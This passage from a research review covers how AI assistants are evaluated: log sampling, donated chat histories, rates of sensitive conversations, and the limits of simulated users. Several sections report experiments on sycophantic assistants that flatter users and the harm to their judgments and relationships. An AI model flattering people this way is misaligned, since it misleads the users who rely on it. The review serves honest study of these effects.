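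Outsiders can't draw a sample from these logs, but they can sometimes get statistics about the logs, which are useful for weighting a sample drawn elsewhere. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) offers usage data for researchers to download. The accompanying analysis covers only consumer plans and excludes the coding agent Codex and the enterprise and education products. It also shows users over 35 sending a growing share of messages, so weights calculated from last year's users may already be slightly wrong.

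### Histories that people donate

ChatGPT users can download their whole chat history and give it to researchers, and users in Europe have a legal right to obtain theirs. An outside researcher can use a donated history to follow one person for months and can also ask the donor questions, which a company analyzing its logs rarely does.

Donated chat histories also include long conversations, which public collections mostly lack. Conversations in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) lasted 16.6 hours on average, counting the gaps between messages, compared with less than half an hour in two other data sets. Their lengths varied enormously, so a few conversations that people returned to for weeks probably account for much of that average. The researchers also required donors to have at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded people who had just started using ChatGPT or had tried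 it and given up.

Some people drop out each time researchers ask for data. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew its participants from an earlier study, in which 767 of 2,884 eligible people had finished and donated their histories. When researchers asked those 767 for data again, 425 sent a ChatGPT history. These 425 were 15% of the eligible people, and all were regular ChatGPT users who did paid studies on Prolific. The researchers called their final sample a "multiply selected cohort."

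People who donate their conversations also differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated conversations from Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, with participants who declined. People were more likely to donate if they were single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. They were less likely to donate if they used the service intensively or had higher well-being. A sample of donors would make users look unhappier than they are and miss some of the heaviest users, who matter most to a study of dependence. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates each person's chance of donating and uses it to correct the results. The correction depends on assumptions about unmeasured reasons for declining, which nobody can check without the missing conversations.

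Most donors also come from online platforms for paid tasks. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used one of these, Clickworker, to reach people whom most studies ignore, and collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. Software replaced names and places with labels such as "[PERSON]" as soon as the files arrived.

Consent is difficult because people rarely remember everything they have typed over two years, and some of it concerns friends or relatives who never consented. Donors to *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) learned in advance that the researchers couldn't delete a history later, because they would protect donors' identities by keeping no link between the person and the data. With CANDOR, the system described in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026), donors choose which platforms, kinds of data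 and dates to share. CANDOR stores those choices with the files, so a researcher can tell whether a month without ChatGPT conversations means that the person stopped using it or decided not to share that month.

### Diaries and prompts at random moments

In 1944 Brunswik had an experimenter follow a student around and stop her at random. Phones can now do this for thousands of people. In experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, a phone prompts people at random moments to report what they are doing or feeling. The main advantage over a questionnaire at the end of the month is that people don't have to remember what happened. As *From Who experiences stress to When It Occurs* explains, people are more likely to remember situations that were recent, unusual or personally important, so the situations they remember are a poor sample of the ones they were in.

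A phone prompt can collect information that a log lacks: why the person asked, what was at stake, and who else they could have asked. But most prompts would arrive when the person isn't using an assistant. Someone who uses one for ten minutes of a 16-hour day would be using it at about 1% of random moments. With six prompts a day, a researcher would catch that person using it about once every 16 days. Asking about the past three hours would catch more uses, though people would forget some. The phone could also send a short survey after randomly selected conversations, which would sample conversations instead of moments.

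Existing studies of chatbots only partly match Brunswik's method. In *Beyond Her* (2026), 102 experienced users of role-play companions filled in three short mood surveys a day during a 14-day study. The researchers had them talk to their preferred companion every day for the first week, so the study measured moods in daily life but partly arranged the chatbot use. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, participants used Woebot and Wysa for two weeks each and recorded moments that felt emotionally significant. Such a diary shows what moves people, but not how common those moments are, because it omits the dull conversations. People also forget to write entries. In *A pilot study of human–AI conversational interaction*, participants kept their diaries so irregularly that the data suffered.

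The questions can distort the sample too. According to *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026), researchers who give people fixed options risk getting answers that only reflect the structure of those options. If the options are work, health and entertainment, someone who asked a chatbot to stop them from texting an ex has to choose one of those. An open question avoids this but takes longer to answer and analyze. Even a well-worded prompt will reach few people in the middle of a crisis, since they are unlikely to stop for a survey.

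### How common sensitive conversations are

Only company logs are large enough to give a useful estimate of how often rare situations occur. The most quoted figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI worked with mental health experts on detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, then used those descriptions to estimate how common such conversations are.

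Two Anthropic studies used conversations with Claude. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions to Claude. They also looked for signs that the person was vulnerable. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), researchers started with 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept one per user, which left about 639,000.

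| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.07% |
| | | ChatGPT messages | 0.01% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.15% |
| | Explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | ChatGPT messages | 0.05% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | ChatGPT users in a week | 0.15% |
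| | | ChatGPT messages | 0.03% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability of the user | Claude conversations | about 0.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Anthropic | Requests for personal guidance | Claude conversations, one per user | about 6% |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Relationships and personal reflection | ChatGPT messages | 1.9% |

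Even these small percentages amount to large numbers of people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* put weekly users above 900 million but gave no new estimates of how many show these signs.

The figures differ mostly because the researchers used different denominators. The share of users with signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is seven times the share of messages with such signs, because a user needs only one such message to count. Chatterji and colleagues' totals imply about 26 messages per user per week, and at that rate the two figures are consistent if each of these users sent about four such messages. The share of users also depends on the length of the period. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, 0.15% of users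 would do so over a year. If every user had an independent 0.15% chance each week, about 7.5% would do so at least once in a year. The true yearly share is presumably somewhere between, but it can't be calculated from the weekly figure alone.

Studies also define their categories differently. Relationship questions made up 12% of the requests for guidance that Anthropic found, or about 0.7% of all the conversations. The figure for ChatGPT was 1.9%, but that category also includes personal reflection, while Anthropic counted only people asking what they themselves should do.

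All four studies used language models to classify messages, and small error rates can greatly distort the count when the target is rare. Suppose that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis, and that a classifier catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In a million messages it would find 90 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so its count would be about 11 times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it must accept some false positives to catch enough real cases, but it doesn't publish its error rates. It also warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

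Sharma and colleagues report more about their classifiers. A small model first removed conversations with no apparent relevance, such as purely technical ones, and kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts a moderate case rated severe as a success. The 0.076% figure is good evidence that such conversations are rare, but not that their rate is below, say, 0.05%.

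Averages over all conversations also don't show where the problems are. About 8% of Claude conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with under 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of use. If half the programmers stopped using Claude, the overall rate would rise even if Claude's behavior stayed the same.

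Sensitive use is also concentrated in a small number of people. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint study by OpenAI and MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations. They compared a random group of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode users with "power users", who had been among the mode's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Most of the roughly 6,000 power users who wrote or spoke mostly in English set off a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a small number set it off in more than half.

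This study shows who accounts for emotional use, but both of its groups consisted of voice users, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for ChatGPT as a whole. In an earlier sample, most of the cues had appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. A random sample of conversations could also include many from one person who talks to ChatGPT all day, and a test built from that sample would partly reflect that person's use.

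### What happened to the person afterwards

Logs record what people and assistants said, but seldom what happened to the people afterwards. Someone who stops replying after a frightening exchange may have calmed down, called a friend or come to harm. Sharma and colleagues searched for people who reported acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written for them. They found signs of people acting on a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and of people regretting a message in 0.018%. They regard these figures as probable lower bounds, because many people who regret following advice never return to say so. That is likely, although false positives could make such small figures too high.

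Logs also don't show what would have happened without the assistant. A person who talks to a chatbot at three in the morning might otherwise have called a helpline or talked to nobody. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance mentioned another source of support, but it couldn't tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom they would have asked instead. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot had made some users' conversations more emotional over time, since events in the users' lives could have been the cause. They ran a randomized trial alongside the log study partly for this reason.

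Researchers can instead collect logs from people who report being harmed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used conversations from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some came through a support organization, and some had already told their stories to journalists. The researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. Such conversations help researchers see what a spiral looks like and write realistic test cases, but researchers can't use them to estimate how often chatbots lead to delusions, because everyone in the sample reported harm. Without similar logs from people who weren't harmed, they also can't identify which features of a conversation predict harm.

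### From a log to a test set

For a team testing how an assistant affects both people with everyday questions and people in crisis, the first step is to write down the reference class, because its boundary alone can change the result, as it did with German and American cities. The description needs to be specific enough for a reader to see who is missing, such as "English-language conversations that logged-in adults had with ChatGPT's consumer plans in March 2026" rather than "conversations with chatbots."

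Next the team chooses whether to sample messages, conversations or people. Messages suit a test of single replies, but many make no sense alone. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "10 more" after asking for activities to do with teenagers. Whole conversations are better for studying harms that build up over many turns. Sampling people is right for estimating how many users a problem affects. For a group of about 130,000 users, Chatterji and colleagues drew one sample in which people counted in proportion to how much they wrote, and another with at most six messages from each person. A team that samples conversations can also take at most one per person, provided it then gives more weight to people who had more conversations.

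The team then divides the log into strata, here crisis and ordinary conversations, and draws at random from each. It should sort the conversations by the person's situation, not by how badly the assistant replied. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests built around cases that existing models handled poorly, and the company states that the "error rates are not representative of average production traffic." Such tests are useful for finding and fixing faults. But they can give a new version an unfair advantage in a comparison with the old one, because an assistant's replies vary from one attempt to the next and the old version might also do better on some of its failures if it tried again. Running both versions afresh on the same cases would remove this advantage.

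A classifier will put some conversations in the wrong stratum. This doesn't bias the overall estimate as long as the crisis stratum is weighted by the share of conversations the classifier put there, correctly or not. But the crisis rate then describes the conversations the classifier flagged, rather than all conversations involving a crisis. If someone hints at suicide too indirectly for the classifier to detect, their conversation goes in the ordinary stratum, where a sample of a few hundred will almost certainly miss it.

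An outside team could take its cases from WildChat or from donated histories and its weights from a company's published statistics. It would have to assume that crisis conversations in WildChat resemble those on ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company can check this. Some researchers also use logs to build simulated users.

Before showing a real conversation to participants, the team has to rewrite it. Even without the name, a friend might recognize the story, and an exact sentence from a public collection is easy to search for. But rewriting can remove what made the conversation difficult. In the experiment with ten medical scenarios, people often left out the symptom that mattered. A language model asked to rewrite such a message may add the symptom, correct the spelling and make the person sound calmer. Replacing a town with "[LOCATION]" can hide which emergency number the person should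 call or which country's immigration law applies.

Someone with permission to see both the original and the rewrite should compare them. That person can count the facts and spelling mistakes in each, check whether the facts emerge in the same order, and have raters who don't know which version they are reading judge how distressed the writer sounds. The team can also give both versions to the same assistant several times. If it recommends seeing a doctor in nine of ten replies to the original but four of ten replies to the rewrite, the rewriting has changed the situation. The team can publish these comparisons without publishing the originals.

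### Weighting the results

Suppose crisis conversations make up 0.1% of use. A random sample of 500 conversations would contain an average of 0.5 crisis conversations, so the team draws 250 from each of two strata, crisis and non-crisis. All numbers in this example are invented, and "harm" means whatever outcome the team defined in advance, such as a participant deciding not to seek urgent help.

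| | Crisis | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations tested | 250 | 250 |
| Harmful outcomes | 20 | 1 |
| Rate of harm | 8% | 0.4% |
| Share of real use | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| Harmful outcomes per million real conversations | 80 | 3,996 |

The raw rate is 21 out of 500, or 4.2%. It describes only a world in which half of all conversations are crises. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, the team multiplies each stratum's rate by its real share and adds the results:

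0.001 × 8% + 0.999 × 0.4% = 0.41%

The raw rate is ten times too high, although nobody made a mistake in the testing.

The weighted rate isn't enough on its own either. If a new version of the assistant halved the harm rate in crisis conversations from 8% to 4%, the weighted rate would fall only from 0.408% to 0.404%, and a reader who saw only that number would conclude that nothing had changed. Someone running a mental health service, where perhaps a fifth of conversations are crises, needs separate rates for crisis and other conversations to work out that 1.9% of their own conversations would end in harm with the old version.

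The weighted rate is also much less certain than it looks, because it depends almost entirely on one harmful outcome among 250 ordinary conversations. Two such outcomes would have doubled the rate to 0.81%, and none would have lowered it to 0.008%. The 95% interval for the ordinary rate runs from under 0.1% to about 2.2%, while the interval for the crisis rate runs from about 5% to 12%. Splitting the sample equally therefore works well for learning about crises but not about the total, so a team that cares most about the total should test many more ordinary conversations.

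Ordinary use produces 98% of the harmful outcomes in this example, but it isn't necessarily the bigger problem, because the harms differ in severity. The typical ordinary harm might be a week's delay in treating a rash, while a crisis harm might be a death. If one crisis harm is as bad as 50 ordinary ones, the two strata do about equal damage. If it is as bad as 1,000, crises account for 95% of the damage. The logs can't be used to determine this ratio, and clinicians may disagree about it. When OpenAI asked experts the simpler question of whether a reply in a mental health conversation was desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The team can report how many outcomes of each severity it found in each stratum, so that readers can apply their own weights.

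## Replacing real users with simulated ones

Researchers often test a new assistant by having a language model, called a simulated user or simulator, write the person's side of the conversation. Recruiting people again for every new version is slow and expensive. Researchers also can't replay a logged conversation with the new assistant, because the person's second message was a response to the old assistant's first reply, and the new assistant may reply differently.

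### How a simulated user works

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) starts from real conversations. A language model reads each one and summarizes what the person wanted. The simulator receives this goal and instructions to act as the user, then writes an opening message. The assistant under test replies, the simulator responds, and they continue until the simulator signals that it has finished or the conversation reaches a maximum length. The assistant never sees the goal, just as it can't see what a real person has in mind.

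Some researchers supply a real opening message, so that the simulator invents only the later ones. Others add a profile describing what the person knows and how they write (for example, in short, impatient messages). A more expensive option is to fine-tune the simulator, or train it further, on messages that real people wrote.

A simulator can reproduce what a person asks for, how they word it, and which facts they reveal when, but it can't show how the exchange affects a person. If a simulated patient with chest pain writes that it will wait until morning, no real person has waited. The message is a prediction of what a person would write, and it could be wrong even if it sounds exactly like a patient.

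Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether language models that predict people's answers well also predict the effects of interventions well. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 interventions about climate change or none. Three language models predicted each person's beliefs, support for policies and actions. Their errors on individual answers were 7% larger than those of ordinary regression models, but their errors on the interventions' effects were about twice as large. Across countries, models and prompts, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (rank correlation of 0.10).

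The largest errors were in predicting what people did, and actions matter most in a study of harm. Beliefs and actions were only weakly correlated among the real participants (0.11) but more strongly in one model's predictions (0.39). A simulated patient who is convinced that a symptom is serious may therefore be too likely to "go" to the hospital. The three models were small, and companies have since replaced them. They also answered surveys instead of holding conversations, so current simulators may make larger or smaller errors.

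### Customers who are too easy to serve

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulators with people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles flight bookings and store returns for a simulated customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, with three conversations for each of 165 tasks, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

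In one task, a person played a customer who wanted to return an air purifier. The person typed a name and a postcode, got an authentication error, tried again, and wasn't sure which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o played the same customer in full sentences and needed three. Across all tasks, 29% of people's messages were three words or shorter, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o used a polite word such as "please" or "sorry" in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people.

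Telling a simulator to be more difficult didn't solve the problem. On 50 tasks, the researchers instructed GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, but it expressed emotion only half as often as it had without those instructions. It also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did. Its overall score for resembling people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

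A simulator that makes the assistant fail more often isn't necessarily more realistic. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports that simulators trained on real conversations lower assistants' apparent performance, exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues found that an assistant did worse with four simulators trained to behave like people than with real people, but they attribute this to the simulators' trouble following complicated instructions. Some simulators opened the conversation by introducing themselves as the customer service agent.

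The people in this study were also playing a role and had no real flights at stake, so 63.6% is not the success rate with real customers. The automatic scoring, which checks whether the agent left the database in the expected state, is also questionable, because people judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful. The study is strong evidence that using simulators changes the result of this test, but weaker evidence about how much it would change customers' own judgments of whether the agent succeeded.

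### Believable individually, wrong as a group

Brunswik wanted each kind of situation to occur as often in a test as it does in the environment. Mehri and colleagues tested 24 simulators for a similar match, using 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from the WildChat collection. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to the assistant. The researchers grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters, then compared the shares of real and simulated conversations in each cluster.

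Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much two sets of shares differ, and is zero when they are identical. It was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing between two sets of real users with similar goals. It was 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing between real users and the closest simulators. The 0.411 may understate the difference, because that simulator's training data overlapped with the test conversations. The next closest simulator scored 0.466.

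Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two best simulators on coding, did well at asking for alternatives and pointing out errors. But it rarely reproduced terse, businesslike messages, and it added greetings, farewells and enthusiastic thanks that real users seldom write. Mixing simulators that behave differently helped a little. Drawing each coding conversation at random from Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence to 0.226.

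Part of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users talked to older versions of ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a newer model, Qwen3.5. Someone who gets a good answer the first time has less reason to complain. Running the simulators with the original assistants would show how much this matters.

Reading a few transcripts is unlikely to reveal such a gap. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained small models to simulate customers, using real support conversations from a telecommunications company. Sixteen employees compared pairs of conversations and could hardly distinguish the best simulator's conversations from real ones. Yet classifiers trained to separate simulated conversations from real ones were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers suggest that each simulated conversation can be plausible while the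 whole set is unrepresentative.

### Why a ranking can be right when the rates are wrong

Other research has been more favorable to simulators. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowd workers got help from one of nine assistants with a math problem or a document, then rated the assistant. GPT-4o simulated the same users, and a language model rated the assistants from the simulated conversations. When the simulator was given only the task, the model's ratings had a rank correlation with people's of 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding user profiles raised these to 0.77 and 0.70, at less than 3% of the cost of using people.

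These correlations are based on the average ratings of 27 groups of conversations for each task, one group for each assistant at each level of difficulty or with each type of document. Individual experiences varied much more. When two people worked on the same document topic with the same assistant, they gave it different ratings 78.5% of the time.

GPT-4o also extracted each profile from the conversation that the simulator then had to imitate. A profile that describes how someone gave feedback may reveal something about how well the assistant did. The correlation could therefore be lower for people whose conversations the researchers haven't seen.

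*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu et al., 2026) compared simulated users with real ones both in aggregate and person by person. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models and ranked them, and GPT-4o did the same in the role of each person. Overall, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the people did, and the model strengths estimated from the two groups correlated at 0.98. But individual people and their simulated counterparts agreed on which of two models was better only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed with each other roughly 78% of the time.

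Both results can hold because random errors average out. A simulator that is only slightly better than guessing about each person can still find the overall favorite by combining nearly 2,000 rankings. Consistent errors don't average out, but they may leave the order unchanged. If polite, forthcoming simulators raised every assistant's success rate by 14 points, the ranking would still be correct even though every rate was too high. SimulatorArena's correlations concern the order of assistants, while Zhou and colleagues' success rates and Mehri and colleagues' clusters concern levels and frequencies.

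The ranking also goes wrong if the assistants differ in how well they handle user behavior that the simulators leave out. An assistant that is good at getting patients to mention a symptom they left out gets no credit for it when simulated patients mention everything at once.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant in conversations with different simulators, keeping everything else the same. Training with a model told to role-play a user raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But on writing tasks, people preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred an assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages to the untrained one 58% of the time, and to the role-play-trained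 one 57% of the time. In all, 283 people took part.

A company that tested the first assistant only with its own simulator would have reported a large improvement that people didn't notice. Making the role-play more realistic helped somewhat. In an automated test on real requests, the assistant trained with basic role-play beat the untrained one 55% of the time. Adding a real opening message or a persona to the role-play raised this to 60% or 61%, and using the fine-tuned simulator raised it to 68%.

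### How simulated users react to disagreement

A simulator may also react to the wrong things. This matters in tests of sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell people what they want to hear, because the simulated user often has to object to see whether the assistant gives in. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Real users who replied pushed back 20.5% of the time after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on the GPT-6 Luna model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

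The simulator's pushback depended much more on whether the assistant was right than real users' pushback did. After a challenge, the simulator pushed back 49% of the time when the assistant was wrong and 21% when the assistant was right, compared with 24% and 19% for real users. Sometimes the simulator even corrected the assistant for endorsing the false belief that the simulator was supposed to hold. A sycophancy test with this simulator would mostly show how assistants respond to valid corrections, and reveal less about whether they give in to mistaken users.

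Another GPT model and two Claude models reacted to disagreement more like people do, though they pushed back too often overall. Language models did all the study's labeling, including judging who was right, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The differences among simulators are still a good reason to check each one separately.

### Blank accounts in place of used ones

Researchers often simplify the assistant's side of the conversation too. They send questions through a programming interface, where the model has no record of earlier conversations. In a person's own account, the assistant may draw on months of them. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 prompts into their own accounts and copy back the answers. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models through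 the programming interface.

Nine of the prompts asked for recommendations, such as restaurants or films, and the models' answers to all nine were more varied in people's own accounts than through the interface. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the interface and 35% of the time in people's accounts. For Patagonia, the figures were 91% and 37%.

The other four prompts came from benchmarks, two about medicine and two about ethics. The researchers chose them because their answers already varied when asked through the interface. The medical answers varied more in people's accounts, which shows that testing with a blank account can miss some of the answers people get. But because these four questions were chosen for their varied answers, they can't show how many benchmark questions are affected.

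Personal history may not explain the whole difference, because a chat app can also give the model its own instructions. Pasting the same prompts into new accounts in the same apps would separate the effect of personal history from that of the app's instructions. Wang and colleagues also tried simulating users' accounts by adding old WildChat conversations or an invented profile to each prompt. The profiles tended to produce more variety than the real accounts. The real accounts weren't fully realistic either, because participants pasted in questions the researchers had chosen.

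### What simulation is good for, and what to check first

Simulation is well suited to finding failures. An assistant that gives a simulated user dangerous advice has still failed, provided a real person might plausibly write the same messages. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) crossed five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six things a user might be seeking, such as approval for a risky decision, and tested nine chatbots with the resulting 30 simulated users. These include combinations that might take a long time to appear in a log. Because the 30 users represent every combination equally, however common each one is, the average over them isn't a rate of harm among patients.

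Researchers can also repeat a simulated conversation with one thing changed, which they couldn't ask of a distressed teenager. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios about adolescents' mental health and varied whether the simulated teenager responded to a chatbot's refusal by accepting it, asking in a different way or applying emotional pressure. Repetition can also be cheap. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) puts the cost of 100 usable conversations at $0.11 with a small specialized model and $205.20 with GPT-5.6-Sol, though real conversations still beat the best simulator by 28.2% on naturalness.

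Before researchers use simulated users to estimate how well an assistant works with people, they need to compare the simulated users with real people on the outcome they plan to report. Asking experts whether the conversations look realistic is not enough. *VERA-MH* (2026) points out that clinicians may be most familiar with therapy transcripts, and that people write to chatbots much more directly than they talk in therapy. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) warns that a simulated user can sound natural and still approve broken work. In the experiment with ten medical scenarios, the simulated patients chose the right action much more often than real participants did, so they would have failed a comparison on outcomes.

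Zhou and colleagues recommend running the full test with simulators and having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks that covers each subject. Researchers should then report whether the ranking and main conclusions hold when people replace the simulators. They should also use different human conversations to build the simulator and to check it. The people in the check should resemble those the results will be applied to, because simulators imitate some demographic and dialect groups less accurately than others, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*.

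A small human sample can also be used to correct a simulated success rate, but this works well only if the assistant usually gets the same result with the simulator as with a person on the same task. Suppose a team runs 1,000 tasks with a simulator and has people do a random 100 of them. On those 100, the assistant succeeds 80 times with the simulator and 64 times with people, so the team subtracts 16 points from the simulator's rate on all 1,000. If the simulator and the person got different results on 30 of the 100 tasks, the corrected rate has a standard error of 5.2 points. The 100 human results alone would have given 4.8, so the 900 extra simulated tasks didn't improve the estimate. If the results differed on only 18 tasks, the standard error falls to 4.0, about the same as if people had done another 40 tasks.

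## Studies in which people bring their own situations

Researchers who want to study real people in realistic situations can ask participants to bring their own. The researchers control the assistant, for example by making one version more flattering than another, and participants discuss something from their own lives with it. The parts of each situation then fit together as they do in ordinary life. Someone who describes a quarrel with her sister knows what they said last time and will have to face her sister again.

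This design also eases the problem of having too few scenarios. If 800 people each discuss a different quarrel, the study has sampled 800 situations, and the ordinary standard error already includes the variation among them. But the researchers can't separate the effect of the person from the effect of the quarrel, because only one person discusses each quarrel. They also hear only one side, so they rarely know what good advice would have been.

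### Flattery about written conflicts and real ones

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested sycophantic assistants with written and real conflicts. For the written ones, they chose four posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In each case, the top comment blamed the writer and GPT-4o did not. Each of 804 participants imagined being the writer of one post and read one reply that agreed with either GPT-4o's judgment or the top comment's.

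Another 800 participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. Afterwards, participants in both experiments rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. When Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science*, they added a second experiment with the written conflicts, in which they told some participants that a person had written the reply.

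The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale differed between people who got the flattering replies and people who got the critical ones.

| | Written conflicts, first experiment | Written conflicts, second experiment | Own conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

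The effect on feeling right was between half and two-thirds as large with people's own conflicts as with written ones, and the effect on willingness to repair was between a third and a half as large. A team using only written conflicts would have found the right direction but probably overestimated the size of both effects.

The average ratings can be estimated from the percentages. After flattery, people rated their own rightness at 5.1 to 5.3 in all three experiments. After criticism, they rated it at 3.3 and 3.6 for the written conflicts but about 4.2 for their own, so they seem to have accepted criticism more readily when the behavior wasn't really theirs. Willingness to repair was around 5 after criticism in all three experiments, but after flattery it was 3.7 and 3.9 for written conflicts and about 4.4 for real ones. People may still want to make up with a real friend after a chatbot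 has told them they did nothing wrong.

That explanation is tentative, because the experiments differed in other ways too. One used a single reply and the other a conversation. The written conflicts were about things like relatives and housework, while the recalled ones were about things like excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business. Forum users had also blamed the writer in every written conflict, whereas nobody had judged the recalled ones. A cleaner test would disguise each participant's conflict and give it to a second participant, who would imagine being the first and talk to the same assistant for the same number of rounds.

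Participants could also choose only certain kinds of conflict from their own lives. The researchers described four types and asked people whether they had experienced something "very similar." This question screened out 881 of the 1,713 recruits. The researchers chose ambiguous, fairly low-stakes types, partly to avoid distressing people. The results therefore apply to conflicts of these types that people could remember and were willing to describe.

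Both ratings measure what people thought and intended just after the conversation. Cheng and colleagues then told participants that the researchers had assigned the AI's opinion in advance. Ethically, they had to explain this, but doing so would have made it hard to learn whether a flattered person later failed to apologize. Other researchers have followed people for longer. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships.

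### What the flattering assistant is compared with

Cheng and colleagues compared the flattering assistant with a harsh one, so some of the 1.04-point difference may come from criticism lowering people's ratings. They acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and report that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral assistant. In one experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic assistant about a conflict blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues instead measured whether people felt they were right and wanted to apologize, so both findings can be true. But the findings suggest that the choice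 of comparison accounts for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, object that comparing two specially instructed assistants can't show what happens when people use an assistant instead of deciding alone. They wanted to avoid picking tasks that suited their hypothesis, so they took 30 decision tasks from an earlier economics study. These included dividing money between a savings account and a stock fund, and deciding how much to give to a stranger. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten tasks and first said which way they were leaning on each. They then made their decisions either without a chat, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to a more sycophantic one.

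The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chat. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it didn't leave them further apart than no chat did.

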